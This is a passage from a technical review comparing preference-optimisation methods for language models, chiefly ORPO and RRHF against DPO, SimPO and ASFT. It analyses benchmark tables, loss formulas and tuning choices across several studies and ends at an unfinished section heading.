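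In their own tests, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. ASFT had a win rate of 32.5% on Arena-Hard, compared with 31.8% for DPO and 28.4% for ORPO. On MT-Bench, the three were within 0.06 points of each other with either GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned the methods over a wider range of settings and found that ORPO did better than ASFT. They also found that comparing the two responses with each other mattered more than scoring them by odds.

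## What did ORPO's own experiments show?

Hong and colleagues compared ORPO with its main competitors by training small models with each method. They also used ORPO to train models of up to 7 billion parameters, which they mostly compared with published chatbots. ORPO always beat SFT and PPO on the small models, but it clearly beat DPO only on the largest of them. The best 7B model scored about as well as a leading DPO-trained chatbot that had used far more data. Weak baselines and differences in training make it hard to tell how much ORPO's loss contributed to these results.

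### Win rates on small models

The small models came from Meta's OPT family and had 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Hong and colleagues trained each one on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and, separately, on UltraFeedback. PPO and DPO started from a model already trained with SFT, while ORPO started from the original OPT model.

For each dataset, Hong and colleagues trained a reward model, built from the 1.3B OPT model, on that dataset's preference pairs. They used it to score the answers, and the answer with the higher reward won. The table shows how often ORPO won, averaged over three rounds of sampled answers.

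| Dataset | Model size | Against SFT | Against PPO | Against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 125M | 84.0% | 66.1% | 41.7% |
| Helpful and Harmless | 350M | 82.7% | 79.4% | 49.4% |
| Helpful and Harmless | 1.3B | 78.0% | 65.9% | 70.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 125M | 73.2% | 71.4% | 48.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 350M | 80.5% | 85.8% | 50.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 1.3B | 69.4% | 65.7% | 57.8% |

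ORPO's highest win rate over SFT on the Helpful and Harmless data was 84.0%. The paper's prose mistakenly gives it as 78.0%, which is the lowest of the three win rates.

ORPO's win rate over DPO rose with model size on both datasets, which Hong and colleagues present as a sign that ORPO scales well. However, its win rate over SFT was lower at 1.3B than at 125M. Together, these trends suggest that DPO got weaker relative to SFT. If the win rates follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the first row implies that DPO beat SFT about 88% of the time at 125M but only 59% at 1.3B. On UltraFeedback, the implied rate rises from 74% at 125M to 80% at 350M, then falls to 62% at 1.3B.

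DPO's learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, may be part of the reason. Hong and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO at every model size, although larger models usually need smaller steps. In *Zephyr* (2023), Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues used a tenth of that rate to train a 7B model with DPO.

The win rates varied little between the three rounds, with standard deviations of about one percentage point or less. But the rounds differed only in sampling new answers from the same models, and retraining the models could have changed the results much more.

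### How strong were the baselines?

PPO was at a particular disadvantage because it was trained to maximise the score of a 350M reward model, but the 1.3B reward model judged its answers. Hong and colleagues attribute its low rewards to this mismatch and to PPO's general instability. On UltraFeedback, ORPO beat the 350M PPO model more often than it beat the SFT model from which PPO had started, so PPO had probably made that model worse by the judge's standard. Xu and colleagues later got better results from PPO by using much larger batches, among other changes, so ORPO's wins here are weak evidence of how it would do against well-tuned PPO.

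The training runs also differed in length. SFT made one pass through the data. DPO then made up to three more passes on the SFT model, while ORPO made up to ten passes. For DPO and ORPO, Hong and colleagues kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out data. For DPO, that was usually the version after the first or second pass, but they don't say which pass the ORPO version came from. If it came after several passes, it had been trained more than the SFT model to imitate the chosen responses, which could explain some of its lead over SFT. A longer SFT run would have shown whether it did.

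The judge is another source of uncertainty. Hong and colleagues don't report how often it agreed with the preferences in the data. The reward model in the RRHF experiments agreed with the human choice on only 68.5% of test pairs from the same Anthropic dataset. No human raters compared ORPO's answers with those of the other methods.

### Phi-2, Llama 2 and Mistral

In their larger tests, Hong and colleagues used UltraFeedback to train Microsoft's Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, and the 7B versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. They evaluated all three on AlpacaEval 2 and its easier predecessor, AlpacaEval 1, in which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from OpenAI's older text-davinci-003.

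| Model | Size | Method | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 2.7B | SFT | 48.37% | 0.11% |
| Phi-2 | 2.7B | SFT, then DPO | 50.63% | 0.78% |
| Phi-2 | 2.7B | ORPO | 71.80% | 6.35% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 7B | RLHF | 71.34% | 4.96% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 13B | RLHF | 81.09% | 7.70% |
| Llama 2 | 7B | ORPO | 81.26% | 9.44% |
| Zephyr-α | 7B | SFT, then DPO | 85.76% | 8.35% |
| Zephyr-β | 7B | SFT, then DPO | 90.60% | 10.99% |
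| Mistral-ORPO-α | 7B | ORPO | 87.92% | 11.33% |
| Mistral-ORPO-β | 7B | ORPO | 91.41% | 12.20% |

The scores for Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr come from the official leaderboard, so only the Phi-2 rows compare methods that the same team applied to the same model. ORPO is far ahead in those rows, but the baselines scored close to zero on AlpacaEval 2. SFT's win rate of 0.11% is about one win in 805 prompts, and DPO's 0.78% is about six. DPO therefore added almost nothing to SFT, perhaps because it suits Phi-2 badly or because the run needed different settings.

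The equivalent test on Llama 2 failed. Hong and colleagues report that both the SFT model and the DPO model built on it gave outputs that "could not be evaluated". They take this as evidence that ORPO can learn quickly from limited data. A fault in the set-up seems a more likely explanation, because the problem appeared after SFT alone. Stanford had already turned a similar model into a working assistant, Alpaca, using SFT on 52,000 examples. The paper's tests of answer diversity nevertheless include a Llama 2 model trained with SFT and DPO.

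The remaining comparison is with Meta's own Llama 2 Chat models. The ORPO model, with 7 billion parameters, easily beat the 7B chat model and matched or beat the 13B one. However, Meta had trained its models on a large amount of human feedback, while the ORPO model learned from responses that GPT-4 had rated highly. GPT-4 models also judged both versions of AlpacaEval, so the ORPO model had an advantage unrelated to its loss function.

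### Mistral-ORPO and Zephyr

Zephyr is the more informative comparison because it also started from Mistral 7B and learned from GPT-4's ratings. Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face first trained it with one pass of SFT on about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo, then ran three passes of DPO on UltraFeedback. Hong and colleagues trained Mistral-ORPO without those conversations, in a single pass through about 61,000 preference pairs. The March version of the ORPO paper understated this difference by giving the number of conversations as 20,000, and the EMNLP version corrected the figure.

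Mistral-ORPO-β scored 1.21 percentage points higher than Zephyr-β on AlpacaEval 2. Each score has a standard error of about one point, so chance could easily explain the gap.

The training data also differed. KAIST AI's model card, *Mistral-ORPO-β (7B)*, lists a cleaned version of UltraFeedback prepared by the data company Argilla. Mistral-ORPO-α was trained on the same version of the dataset as Zephyr-β, so it is the fairer comparison. It leads Zephyr-β by only 0.34 points on AlpacaEval 2 and trails it on AlpacaEval 1. Better data may therefore account for most of Mistral-ORPO-β's lead.

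Results on other tests were mixed. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that software can check, such as a minimum number of words. The strict score below is the share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction. The looser score is the share of individual instructions it followed, with some allowance for formatting. The last four rows are standard tests of knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

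| Test | Zephyr-β | Mistral-ORPO-α | Mistral-ORPO-β |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.23 | 7.32 |
| IFEval, whole prompts, strict | 42.3% | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| IFEval, single instructions, loose | 57.7% | 61.6% | 66.2% |
| ARC | 62.0 | – | 60.7 |
| MMLU | 61.1 | – | 59.5 |
| HellaSwag | 84.4 | – | 85.0 |
| Winogrande | 77.7 | – | 79.6 |

Mistral-ORPO-β and Zephyr-β effectively tied on MT-Bench. On the second question of each conversation, Mistral-ORPO-β scored 7.00 and Zephyr-β 6.98, although Mistral-ORPO-β was trained only on single-turn conversations. The choice of judge mattered slightly. Hong's blog post *Reference-free Monolitic Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO)* used Google's Gemini Pro instead of GPT-4, and it gave the Mistral-ORPO model 7.60 and Zephyr-β 7.40.

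ORPO's best result is on IFEval, which does not use a language model to judge answers. Both ORPO models beat Zephyr-β by a wide margin on whole prompts, and Mistral-ORPO-β slightly exceeded Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a much larger model that scored 52.1%. However, Hong and colleagues took the Zephyr and Mixtral scores from a Twitter post, so differences in how the tests were run could account for part of the gap.

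KAIST AI also reported that Mistral-ORPO-β had a length-controlled win rate of 14.7% on AlpacaEval 2. This is higher than its raw rate of 12.20%, so its score didn't come from long answers.

In the Zephyr experiments, Tunstall and colleagues applied DPO directly to Mistral 7B, without SFT, and the model performed terribly. ORPO, whose loss includes imitation, started from the same base model and reached roughly Zephyr's level in one stage. Hong and colleagues didn't report results for a Mistral model trained with SFT and then DPO on the same 61,000 pairs, so their experiments don't show whether merging the two stages gives a better model or just a simpler procedure.

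### Changing the weight on the preference term

Hong and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with three values of λ and tracked the average log-probabilities.

| λ | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rose | Did not fall, and stayed close to the chosen ones |
| 0.5 | Rose | Fell |
| 1.0 | Fell | Fell further |

The first two rows are expected from the gradient, since a larger λ pushes the rejected response down harder. The fall in the chosen responses at λ = 1.0 is more surprising, because the loss always pulls them up. For the wrongly ranked pair in the earlier worked example, λ = 1.0 pulls the chosen response up with a strength of 1.92 and pushes the rejected one down with 1.06.

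The chosen response's probability can still fall because the two responses share parameters, but only if the interaction between them is strong. If their gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a plain gradient step on that pair lowers the chosen response's probability only when the rejected response's gradient is more than 3.6 times as long as the chosen one's. This is only a rough guide, because the optimizer used in practice rescales the gradients.

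The same λ can also affect another model differently. In OPT-350M, λ = 1.0 left the chosen responses about as probable as under SFT.

The choice of λ affected which tasks Mistral did well on. On MT-Bench, the model trained with λ = 1.0 was worse at maths, reasoning and extraction (finding information in a given text) than the one trained with λ = 0.1. It was better at roleplay, humanities and STEM, where the questions mostly ask for explanations. Hong and colleagues suggest that a high λ makes the model adapt too closely to the chosen responses in the training data. They think this helps with open-ended questions, where a judge can reward good style, but hurts when there is one right answer.

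That explanation is hard to reconcile with the log-probabilities, since the chosen responses became less probable at λ = 1.0. Alternatively, the stronger push against rejected responses may also have suppressed correct steps and facts in them. The pattern itself is tentative, because MT-Bench has only ten questions in each category and Hong and colleagues compared one model at each setting.

According to an appendix in the ORPO paper, the learning rate and the number of passes were the only settings that had to be chosen for ORPO. But the experiments used a λ of 0.25 for Phi-2, 0.2 for Llama 2 and 0.1 for Mistral. Given how much λ changed Mistral's behaviour, anyone using ORPO on a new model should expect to tune λ as well.

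### ORPO on larger models

Later in 2024, RainbowPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 51.7% on AlpacaEval 2, far above Mistral-ORPO-β's 14.7%, although RainbowPO started from a stronger model.

Hong and colleagues acknowledged that they had compared ORPO with only a few other methods and tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters. They also wanted to try more varied training data. Mistral-ORPO-β was weak at maths and coding, and they thought this might be because UltraFeedback contained too little of either.

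A much larger model followed within weeks, when Hugging Face worked with Argilla and KAIST to test ORPO at scale (*Model Card for Zephyr 141B-A35B*, 2024). The team started from Mixtral-8x22B, which has 141 billion parameters but uses only 39 billion for each token, not 35 billion as the new model's name implies. They trained it on 7,000 preference pairs from multi-turn conversations. Three passes through the data took 1.3 hours on 32 Nvidia H100 chips.

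| Model | MT-Bench | IFEval | BBH | AGIEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 141B-A35B (ORPO) | 8.17 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 44.2 |
| DBRX Instruct | 8.26 | 52.1 | 48.5 | 41.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 8.30 | 55.1 | 45.3 | 47.7 |

BBH tests difficult reasoning, and AGIEval consists of questions from human exams. The results resemble those of the 7B models, with a clear lead on IFEval but not on MT-Bench. They show that ORPO can turn a very large base model into a usable assistant with little data, but not that it does this better than SFT or DPO, because the other two chatbots came from different base models and the card has no results for other methods on Mixtral-8x22B. Hugging Face also warns that the model had no preference training for safety and could produce problematic outputs.

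The team behind PLLuM, a family of Polish language models, also used ORPO. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes the models in detail. They have between 8 and 70 billion parameters, according to slides on gov.pl, the Polish government's website. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025) reports that ORPO was the most effective method the team tried, ahead of DPO, PPO and KTO, which learns from answers labelled individually as good or bad. The training data consisted of more than 40,000 manually annotated examples.

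The PLLuM team applied ORPO after a separate SFT stage, so their result supports ORPO's loss more than its single-stage design. They were also describing their experiments in general and didn't say which model sizes they compared. Success on some models doesn't guarantee success on others. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), ORPO cut Llama-3.2-3B's average score across MT-Bench's eight categories from 6.33 to 2.12.

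## How do RRHF and ORPO perform when other researchers tune them?

Two large studies tuned ORPO alongside its competitors, and the earlier one also tuned RRHF. In the 2024 study, both methods improved on SFT but usually scored below DPO. In the 2026 study, ORPO matched the best methods, but only after the researchers removed its imitation term and added a new setting.

### Four settings in the SimPO study

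Meng and colleagues compared their method, SimPO, with eight others, including RRHF, ORPO and DPO. They tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a Base and an Instruct setting. For the Base settings, they first ran SFT on about 200,000 conversations from the UltraChat dataset, then trained on UltraFeedback's preference pairs. For the Instruct settings, they started from the developers' own chat models. They generated five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt with each chat model, then used PairRM, a small ranking model, to select the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one.

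The first table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. According to Zhao and colleagues, controlling for length raises the benchmark's correlation with the Chatbot Arena rankings from 0.93 to 0.98.

| Setting | SFT | RRHF | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 8.4 | 11.6 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1 | 25.3 | 24.5 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-Base | 6.2 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
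| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0 | 31.3 | 28.5 | 40.3 | 44.7 |

The second gives win rates on Arena-Hard.

| Setting | SFT | RRHF | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 1.3 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 12.6 | 18.1 | 20.8 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3-Base | 3.3 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 22.3 | 26.5 | 25.8 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

On AlpacaEval 2, ORPO came close to DPO with the Mistral models but scored 6 and 12 points lower with the two Llama 3 models. Neither RRHF nor ORPO was clearly better overall. ORPO led by three points on Mistral-Base, and RRHF led by about as much on Llama-3-Instruct. The gaps on the other two models were smaller than the uncertainty, since each score has a standard error of about one point.

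The order was different on Arena-Hard in one setting, Mistral-Instruct, where DPO came last of the four preference methods and ORPO almost tied with SimPO. ORPO's 95% confidence interval, 19.1 to 22.5, lies above DPO's, 15.2 to 18.0. The two models' answers were about equally long, so length doesn't explain ORPO's lead. The methods scored almost the same on MT-Bench. On Llama-3-Instruct, GPT-4 gave all four preference-trained models between 7.9 and 8.0, and the starting model 8.1.

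Some of the RRHF scores are uncertain because they differ between the paper's main table and its appendix. For Llama-3-Base, both tables contain the same three pairs of AlpacaEval scores, but the pairs are matched differently to RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO. RRHF's length-controlled rate is 12.1% in the main table and 10.8% in the appendix. For Mistral-Base, RRHF's Arena-Hard score is 5.8% in the main table and 6.9% in the appendix. RRHF stays behind ORPO and DPO in both cases.

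### How the three losses differ

For one chosen and one rejected response, with average log-probabilities s_c and s_r, the losses are:

RRHF: max(0, s_r − s_c) − λ log π(y_c | x)

ORPO: −s_c − λ log σ(log odds_c − log odds_r)

SimPO: −log σ(β s_c − β s_r − γ)

In Meng and colleagues' formula for RRHF, λ weights the imitation term, whereas in ORPO it weights the preference term.

| | RRHF | ORPO | SimPO |
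|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a response | Average log-probability | Log odds, from the average log-probability | Average log-probability times β |
| Penalty for a wrong order | Rises in a straight line from zero | Logistic | Logistic |
| Margin | None | None | γ |
| Imitation term | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reference model | No | No | No |

SimPO thus combines RRHF's score with the logistic penalty that ORPO and DPO use, adds a margin, and drops the imitation term. The next table shows how strongly each method's preference term pulls up s_c when s_c is −1.0 and s_r varies. The ORPO figures leave out the factor λ, and the SimPO figures use β = 2 and γ = 1, its settings for Llama-3-Base.

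| Lead of the chosen response, s_c − s_r | RRHF | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1 | 0.92 | 1.60 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

RRHF's ranking loss stops pushing two responses apart once they are in the right order. SimPO keeps pushing strongly until the chosen response has a clear lead, partly because its loss includes a target margin, γ. When Meng and colleagues set γ to zero, SimPO's length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 16.8% on Mistral-Base, but only from 32.1% to 30.9% on Mistral-Instruct. SimPO without a margin still beat RRHF by more than five points in both settings, so the margin can't account for the whole difference between the two methods.

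The missing imitation term probably accounts for much of the rest. In a later experiment on Llama-3-Instruct, Meng and colleagues ranked the sampled answers with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, and retrained every method. They also trained SimPO with an added imitation loss.

| Method | Imitation term | PairRM labels | ArmoRM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | Yes | 31.3 | 37.9 |
| ORPO | Yes | 28.5 | 38.1 |
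| DPO | No | 40.3 | 48.2 |
| SimPO | No | 44.7 | 53.7 |
| SimPO with imitation | Yes | – | 41.4 |

Adding an imitation loss lowered SimPO's score by 12 points, leaving it only slightly ahead of ORPO and RRHF. The two other methods with an imitation term, SLiC-HF and CPO, also scored low, at about 34%, but KTO scored about as low, at 34.1%, without one. Meng and colleagues don't report the weight they gave SimPO's imitation loss, and a smaller weight might have lowered the score less.

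The quality of the preference labels affected scores almost as much as the choice of method. Better labels raised RRHF's score by 6.6 points and ORPO's by 9.6. RRHF with the better labels came within three points of DPO with the old labels.

### Was the comparison fair to RRHF and ORPO?

Meng and colleagues were promoting SimPO, but they tried to give its competitors a fair chance. They warn that earlier papers often tuned their baselines too little, and they tried four learning rates for every method. They still searched more settings for SimPO, whose β and γ ranges allowed 12 combinations, compared with four values of λ for RRHF, four for ORPO and three values of β for DPO.

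Meng and colleagues also tested RRHF in a reduced form. RRHF can learn from a whole ranking, and in the original experiments it usually ranked six answers. In the Instruct settings, each prompt had five scored answers, enough for ten pairs, but the study trained RRHF on only the best and the worst.

The search over weights for RRHF's imitation term may also have missed the useful range, because it went no lower than 0.1. If the software summed that term over tokens, as the printed formula does, imitation would have been at least 20 times as strong as the ranking term for a 200-token response. If the software averaged it instead, the ranking term would have been ten times as strong as the imitation term at a weight of 0.1, and the search would have covered a much more useful range.

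Meng and colleagues started ORPO from the same SFT model as the other methods, so it was no longer a single-stage method. They say ORPO performed better this way than when it started from the base model. They kept its imitation term, so the model continued learning to imitate chosen responses after a full SFT stage had already taught it to write chatbot answers.

Whether RRHF or ORPO scores higher also depends on the judge. *ConfPO* (2025) uses a different GPT-4 Turbo judging set-up for AlpacaEval 2. Its Arena-Hard scores for RRHF and ORPO are identical to those of Meng and colleagues, so it probably evaluated the same models.

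| Setting | RRHF, original judge | ORPO, original judge | RRHF, ConfPO's judge | ORPO, ConfPO's judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 11.6 | 14.7 | 12.7 | 18.7 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 25.3 | 24.5 | 36.0 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-Base | 12.1 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 17.6 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 31.3 | 28.5 | 35.4 | 36.7 |

With the new judge, ORPO overtook RRHF on Llama-3-Instruct and went from a tie to a clear lead on Llama-3-Base. RRHF gained more than ten points on Mistral-Instruct. A two- or three-point difference between these methods on AlpacaEval 2 is therefore weak evidence of which is better.

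Many later papers contain the same numbers, which can make the results look better replicated than they are. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) openly takes its scores for RRHF, ORPO and the other baselines from the SimPO paper. Of these baselines, it retrained only SimPO, which scored 51.9% instead of 53.7%. *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) and *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describe extensive tuning of their baselines. Yet their AlpacaEval 2 scores for DPO, SimPO and four other methods match the SimPO paper's to the last decimal in all four settings, including two scores that the SimPO paper's own appendix contradicts.

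Independent tuning would be valuable because results depend heavily on the settings. When Liao and colleagues varied β for DPO on Mistral-Base, 0.01 worked fairly well, but all the other values they tried scored much lower on MT-Bench, and some made the model worse than the SFT model it started from. SimPO's scores also varied widely with γ.

### ORPO in one stage and in two

Gorbatovski and colleagues presented a more controlled comparison at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. They first asked whether ORPO benefits from combining imitation and preference training in one stage. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in several ways, using only UltraFeedback. They used its chosen responses for SFT, so the two-stage models didn't learn from extra conversations. One-stage ORPO could make two passes through the data, which gave it about as much training as one pass of SFT and one of preference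 training.

| Starting point | Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SFT | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Base model | ORPO | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| SFT model | ORPO | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT model | ORPO's preference term only | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT model | DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Moving imitation into its own stage raised ORPO's win rate by more than nine points and brought it level with DPO. Adding an SFT stage without removing the imitation term didn't help. The slight drop from 14.8% to 13.4% could be due to chance, but it doesn't support Meng and colleagues' finding that ORPO does better when it starts from an SFT model.

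Gorbatovski and colleagues had predicted the improvement from the algebra of the loss, which shows that ORPO's preference term already includes some imitation. The learning rate may also have contributed, because one-stage ORPO has to use the same rate for SFT and the preference term. In their two-stage runs, the best rate for the preference term was 5 × 10⁻⁷, a twelfth of the rate for SFT.

The one-stage result might improve with a wider search, because the best λ (1.0) and the best learning rate (10⁻⁵) were each the highest value tried. This λ is also ten times the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral.

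A separate SFT stage needn't be large. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained SFT models on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat's roughly 208,000 conversations, then applied each preference method to them. With 5% to 10% of the conversations (about 10,000 to 21,000), the methods reached at least 95% of their score with the full dataset. ORPO's performance dropped more than DPO's when there was very little SFT data, and at 3% it fell behind both DPO and ASFT, the related method that scores each response separately. DPO's reference model may have helped by limiting how far training moved the model.

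### Adding a β to ORPO

Gorbatovski and colleagues also added a factor inside ORPO's preference term:

L = −log σ(β × log OR)

The original ORPO is the case β = 1. Unlike λ, this β changes how the strength of the push depends on how well the model ranks the pair. Ignoring the factor 1/(1 − P), that strength is β × σ(−β × log OR). Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 cuts it from 0.58 to 0.27 for a misranked pair with a log odds ratio of −0.34, but raises it from 0.05 to 0.09 for a well-ranked pair with a log odds ratio of 3. A smaller β therefore spreads training more evenly over easy and hard pairs.

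Tuning β raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate by 3.5 points on Llama 3.1 8B. When the smaller Llama 3.2 3B summarized Reddit posts, ORPO's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose by 7 points. ASFT gained more, 8.3 points on the first test and 43.4 on the second, because it had done badly without β.

### Eight methods under the same conditions

With both changes in place, Gorbatovski and colleagues could compare ORPO with seven other methods on equal terms. Every method started from the same UltraChat-trained SFT model and used the same UltraFeedback pairs. Most runs covered at least six values of β and several learning rates. The paper's experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

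They divided the methods by how the loss uses the scores of the two responses. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change the loss. A pointwise loss separately raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's. The table gives each method's best result.

| Method | Type | 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 8B, Arena-Hard |
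|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 |

On the 8B model, ORPO had the highest AlpacaEval score and the second-highest Arena-Hard score, but the four pairwise methods were so close that chance could explain their order. SimPO's advantage over DPO was less than one point here, compared with four to six points in the SimPO paper. Raheja and Pochhi recommend SimPO as the default for most users, partly because it "consistently outperforms DPO", but this comparison gives much weaker grounds for choosing it.

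ORPO was also the most sensitive to its settings. Its three best runs on the 8B model averaged 25.7%, the lowest of the pairwise methods, and their scores varied about three times as much as DPO's. Someone with time for only a few runs could easily get a worse model from ORPO than from DPO.

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that comparing the preferred and rejected responses directly matters more than the choice of score. The clearest evidence is that ORPO did 7.4 points better than ASFT. Both methods score responses by their log odds, but only ORPO compares the two scores. DPO also compares them but calculates them differently, and its results were only 1.4 points from ORPO's. If they're right, the odds ratio that gave ORPO its name isn't an important reason for its performance.

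They checked the pattern by dividing the eight methods into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways. On the 8B model, the division into pairwise and pointwise methods produced the largest gap between the groups on all four measures. If the labels were irrelevant, this would happen on a given measure about one time in 70. The test doesn't measure how much the results would change if someone retrained the models. The classification is also less clear-cut than it appears in the table, because Cal-DPO's loss contains both a pairwise comparison and separate terms for each response.

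The gap between the groups also appeared with Mistral 7B, but the groups differed little on AlpacaEval 2 with the 3B model. On the Reddit summaries, seven of the eight methods won more than 90% of comparisons, and the eighth, ASFT, won 87%.

Language models judged all these tests, so Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on maths problems, where software can check the answers. The figures are average accuracies over six sets of problems.

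| Method | Type | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 22.2% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 29.0% | 30.8% |

ORPO tied with DPO on the 14B model, where every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. On the 7B model, the two groups' scores overlapped. ORPO's best β was 0.001 for the 7B model and 0.005 for the 14B model. At such small values, σ(−β × log OR) stays close to 0.5 for any realistic pair, so ORPO pushes almost equally hard whether or not the model already ranks the pair correctly. The version of ORPO that did well in maths therefore behaved very differently from the original, whose push fades as the ranking improves.

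### Why might direct comparison work better?

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity. The responses to some prompts all score high and the responses to others all score low, for reasons unrelated to quality. A model only needs the differences within each prompt to rank responses, but a pointwise loss also pushes it to change the overall level of each prompt's scores.

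Suppose the chosen and rejected responses to one prompt have log odds of −1 and −2, and those to another prompt have 2 and 1. In both cases, the chosen response's log odds are higher by 1. The table shows how strongly training pushes each score when β = 1.

| Prompt | Loss | Push up on the chosen response | Push down on the rejected response | Net effect on the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | ORPO | 0.27 | 0.27 | None |
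| Low scores | ASFT | 0.73 | 0.12 | Up 0.61 |
| High scores | ORPO | 0.27 | 0.27 | None |
| High scores | ASFT | 0.12 | 0.73 | Down 0.61 |

ASFT pushes the two prompts' scores towards the same level, even though the model already ranks both pairs correctly. ORPO's preference term treats the two prompts identically. Gorbatovski and colleagues prove that the upward and downward pushes on the scores cancel for every pairwise loss. Training can still shift the overall level of the scores as a side effect, because they all depend on the same parameters.

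To test the idea, they trained tiny neural networks to rank pairs of numbers. All the losses worked equally well until they added a constant to both numbers for half the prompts. The pairwise losses then ranked more pairs correctly than the others, most clearly in networks with about three hidden units. The difference disappeared in networks with more than four hidden units, which could both correct for the constant and learn the ranking.

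Gorbatovski and colleagues think the same thing happens in language models. If a task is very hard for a model, no loss works well, and if it is very easy, all of them do. Pairwise losses have an advantage only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Measurements on the trained 8B models fit this account, since the scores of the pairwise models varied more from prompt to prompt. But the results on the 3B models were mixed, and the study had no independent measure of difficulty. Without one, a task could be called intermediate just because a gap appeared there, so testing the explanation would require predicting in advance where the gap will appear.

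### Why ORPO's rank changed

The high ranking in the 2026 study belongs to a modified ORPO, which had a separate SFT stage, no imitation term and a tuned β. Meng and colleagues tested ORPO with its imitation term and without β. The closest match in the later study is the run that applied the full ORPO loss to an SFT model, and the results agree fairly well:

| Study | Starting point | ORPO with imitation | DPO |
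|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B after SFT | 12.2 | 18.2 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B after SFT | 13.4 | 23.4 |

ORPO trailed DPO by a wide margin in both studies. In the later study, removing the imitation term added 10.7 points, far more than tuning β did. This fits Meng and colleagues' finding that an imitation term badly hurt SimPO.

Differences in tuning help explain why SimPO's lead over DPO also shrank. The lowest β that Meng and colleagues tried for DPO was 0.01. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best chat results with lower values, 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 on Mistral 7B.

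One-stage ORPO is still useful to someone who wants a single training run, since it more than doubled the SFT model's win rate in the later study. On Mistral 7B, KAIST AI's one-stage model, Mistral-ORPO-β, had a length-controlled win rate of 14.7%, the same as ORPO after SFT in Meng and colleagues' tests, where DPO reached 15.1%. Combining the stages may therefore hurt some base models more than others, although KAIST AI used a cleaner version of the preference data.

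Both studies used models with at most 14 billion parameters and trained them on fixed sets of pairs. Gorbatovski and colleagues caution that their explanation may not apply when a model keeps generating new answers during training. Rankings can also change with model size. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), SimPO had the lowest accuracy of four methods on a 3B model, at 6.9%, and the highest of five on a 7B model, at 85.8%.

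Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test RRHF, so it has had no comparable second test. Its ranking loss is pairwise, and its imitation term may limit its performance, as ORPO's did. But an SFT stage beforehand might not replace that term, since the BRIO model could not write summaries after training on a similar loss without imitation.

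## How much computation do they save, and what do they still need?

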